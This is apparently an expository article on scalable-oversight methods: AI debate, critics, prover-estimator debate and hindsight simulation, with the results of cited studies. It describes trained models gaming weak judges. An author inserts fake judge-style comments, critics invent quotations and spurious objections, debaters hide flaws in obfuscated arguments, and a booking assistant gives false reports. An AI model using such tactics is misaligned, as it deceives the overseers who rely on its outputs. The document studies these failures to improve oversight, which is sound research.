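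Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for the right answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, reports that an AI judge in one study believed the single adviser about 90% of the time. Even if it accepted every correct answer, it must have accepted at least 80% of the wrong ones. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), used a judge trained to give well-calibrated probabilities. According to the talk, debate was still the only method in which the judge became significantly more accurate as the debaters grew stronger.

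A debater who quotes the decisive sentence from a hidden passage gives the judge new evidence. That is useful, but it doesn't show that debate helps a judge who already has the evidence. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage. Two studies from 2022, in which people read short debates about QuALITY passages, found no improvement in accuracy.

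### A critic before a judge who sees everything

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a proposed solution from a stronger model. In consultancy, that model also argued for its solution. In debate, a second copy of the model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree.

The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to its performance on correct and wrong solutions. The last column covers a sample of the judge's right verdicts and shows how often it worked through the problem itself rather than just summarizing the arguments.

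| Author and critic | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checks for itself, without → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +7 to +14 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +16 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | No significant change | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | No significant change | 67% → 53% |

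In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the miss rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points and hardly changed the false rejection rate, so the reward for correctness rose by about the same amount. The critic gave the judge something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judges tended to take its comments on trust.

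Most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts, and adding a second adviser on the author's side did not help as much as the critic. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest testing beforehand whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge and whether the judge checks what the critic writes. That advice is sensible, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a general rule.

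### Debate with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. With debate, people reached 70.1% accuracy, and language models instructed to imitate such people reached 78.5%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

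The 16-point gain from debate is less impressive than it seems. The group began below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, so a debate that left everyone guessing would also have raised accuracy by almost nine points. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, so the final figure has a margin of error of about ten points. Debate probably made people more accurate, but they were still far from reliable.

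Model judges had mixed results. When Carro and colleagues gave them no particular prior belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though chance could explain the fall.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers work together instead of giving opposing speeches. They reduce their disagreement to smaller claims that a weak judge can check. This raised judge accuracy by 12.9% on average.

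### Training with a critic

Better verdicts on finished answers don't guarantee better training, because the author and the critic both adapt to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on competition-style math. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to write solutions and to criticize them, while the judge, a weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model, stayed fixed. The author's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that favored it, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

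Without a critic, the author's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. The author learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's own, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer, and the author's accuracy stayed near its peak.

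Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with a critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without one. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so preventing the later decline matters more than the two extra points.

The critic can exploit the judge too. Its reward is the rejection rate, which in the notation of the acceptance formula is

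1 − A = pf + (1 − p)(1 − m)

If p is the author's accuracy, a one-point rise in the false rejection rate adds p points to this reward, while a one-point fall in the miss rate adds 1 − p. At 75% accuracy, the critic therefore gains three times as much per point by discrediting correct solutions as by exposing wrong ones. This incentive grows as the author becomes more accurate.

The experiments fit this calculation. In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote long attacks and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, although this sometimes prevented a full explanation. The critic still learned to quibble over the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which the author became more accurate even though the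 critic had learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. This can happen as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations. Letting the author reply made the judge more reliable again. Elasky and colleagues, by contrast, found that rebuttals add little, perhaps because their critics had not been trained to win and so made fewer false claims for a rebuttal to answer.

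### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate depends on someone being able to point to the error. A dishonest debater can prevent this by giving an argument so complicated that neither side knows where it fails. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trace this obfuscated-arguments problem to a 2020 report by Barnes.

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong, but neither debater knows which. If the opponent challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100 and side with the dishonest debater, a miss rate of 99%. The judge could lower the miss rate by distrusting every long argument whose steps nobody can fully verify, but this would raise the false rejection rate, because correct arguments of this kind would fail too.

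In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a remedy. As Guan and Hou describe it, the prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it rates as least accurate, and the process repeats with that claim until it reaches one simple enough for a trusted judge to check.

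The estimator can express doubt without finding the flaw. If it gives each of 100 independent steps a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The prover gains nothing on average by disputing one step, because 99% is a fair estimate for that step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a prover with a correct claim and a suitable argument can expect a positive reward, and that a prover with a false claim can expect a negative one if the estimator's probabilities are accurate. The proof needs three main assumptions:

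- **Provability.** The prover can break the claim down into pieces that the judge is able to check.
- **Best responses.** The estimator has learned the best strategy against the prover.
- **Stability.** Small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the main claim.

Stability is hard to satisfy. Suppose each step in a correct 100-step argument should get a 99.9% probability of being right, which gives the whole argument a 90% chance. An estimator that lowers each step to 99% reduces that chance to 37%, but the prover can show an error of only 0.9 percentage points on any single step. The honest prover would lose, so the guarantee doesn't cover long arguments in which every step is essential. Arguments with several independent lines of support are less vulnerable to such small errors.

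Guan and Hou tried to train models this way on QuALITY. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed. Its smaller claims often had little to do with the main one. Guan and Hou conclude that the failure is structural, but most of their experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, and some used 3 or 8 billion. They also did not test obfuscated arguments. The results show that the method is hard to train at this scale, but not whether it would work with stronger models.

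### Recognizing an error and explaining it

Developers can also train a critic outside a debate. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, although their own summaries were harder to criticize. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, which learned to criticize code partly from bugs that people had planted. It helped reviewers find errors but sometimes reported bugs that did not exist.

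A critic lowers m when it names a real flaw and raises f when it invents one that the judge believes. Suppose a judge misses 30% of wrong answers (m) and rejects 10% of correct ones (f). If a critic exposes half of the missed errors, m falls to 15%. If it also persuades the judge to reject 5% of the correct answers it would have accepted, f rises to 14.5%. The reward for correctness still rises from 0.60 to about 0.71.

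A critic may recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to explain why. In OpenAI's 2022 work, Saunders and colleagues compared how well models detected flawed answers with how well they described the flaws. They concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they cannot or do not put into a critique. This gap matters because a judge can check a flaw that the critic names, but has to take an unexplained verdict of "wrong" on trust.

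In 2026, Kenton and colleagues found a related gap when they used the answer key to train a critic. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as correct or wrong when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the fixed judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too resistant to changing its verdicts or that its verdicts were too noisy. Stating the flaw clearly may therefore not be enough if the judge can't follow the explanation.

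Critiques can also go directly to the author. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a weaker model's comments to help a stronger model revise its answers, then trains the stronger model on the results. Even comments that give only a general direction can help, as long as they are not misleading. This raises p, the share of correct answers, but not the judge's ability to find errors. It works only if the author can tell good comments from bad ones or someone filters the comments first.

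### Errors that critics and judges share

A critic can't expose an error that it doesn't recognize. In the three successful pairings that Elasky and colleagues studied, the judge's score ended within three points of the critic's, and when the critics made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong solutions. For errors that the author, critic and judge all miss, m stays at 100%.

Extra judges add little when they share errors, as Zhou's panel did. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate when several votes come from the same model. On one benchmark, the correlation ρ was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. By a standard formula, n correlated votes reduce random error about as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes are therefore worth about 1.04 independent votes at ρ = 0.95 and about 1.3 at ρ = 0.7.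 Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

Carro and colleagues also found that when panels of similar models discussed their verdicts, judges who were alone or in a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than judges in a wrong minority corrected themselves. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Weighting votes by confidence worked best for human judges, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method of combining judges significantly improved the accuracy of model panels.

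### Rating an answer after its consequences

A judge who misses an error in an answer may notice it after someone acts on the answer. Users of the simulated booking assistant, for example, would have rated its false reports badly once they discovered they had no booking.

Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes dangerous. *RLHS* (2025), short for Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, therefore shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the assistant. On three tasks in which an assistant advises a user, this method served users significantly better than ordinary RLHF based on immediate ratings, and their satisfaction remained high. Measuring benefit separately was important because satisfaction alone could have risen through better persuasion.

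The method changes m by giving the judge new information. Suppose the judge would at first accept a share m of wrong answers, and the simulation reveals the problem in a share s of those. The new miss rate is

m(1 − s)

With m = 50% and s = 80%, it falls to 10%. The simulation can also show a bad outcome for a correct answer. If this leads the judge to reject a share b of the correct answers that the judge would otherwise have accepted, f rises to f + (1 − f)b.

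The value of s depends on the simulator and the assistant's errors, so it can fall during training. If the assistant shifts toward errors that the simulator never reveals, s drops to zero and the miss rate returns to 50%, even though every evaluator sees an outcome before rating. *RLHS* also notes that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages.

A simulator that makes the same factual errors as the assistant would confirm them. Suppose both models have wrongly learned that a restaurant is open on Mondays. If the assistant recommended it for Monday dinner, the simulator would describe a pleasant meal and the evaluator would approve the recommendation. A real customer would find the restaurant closed, and a rating collected afterward would count against the recommendation.
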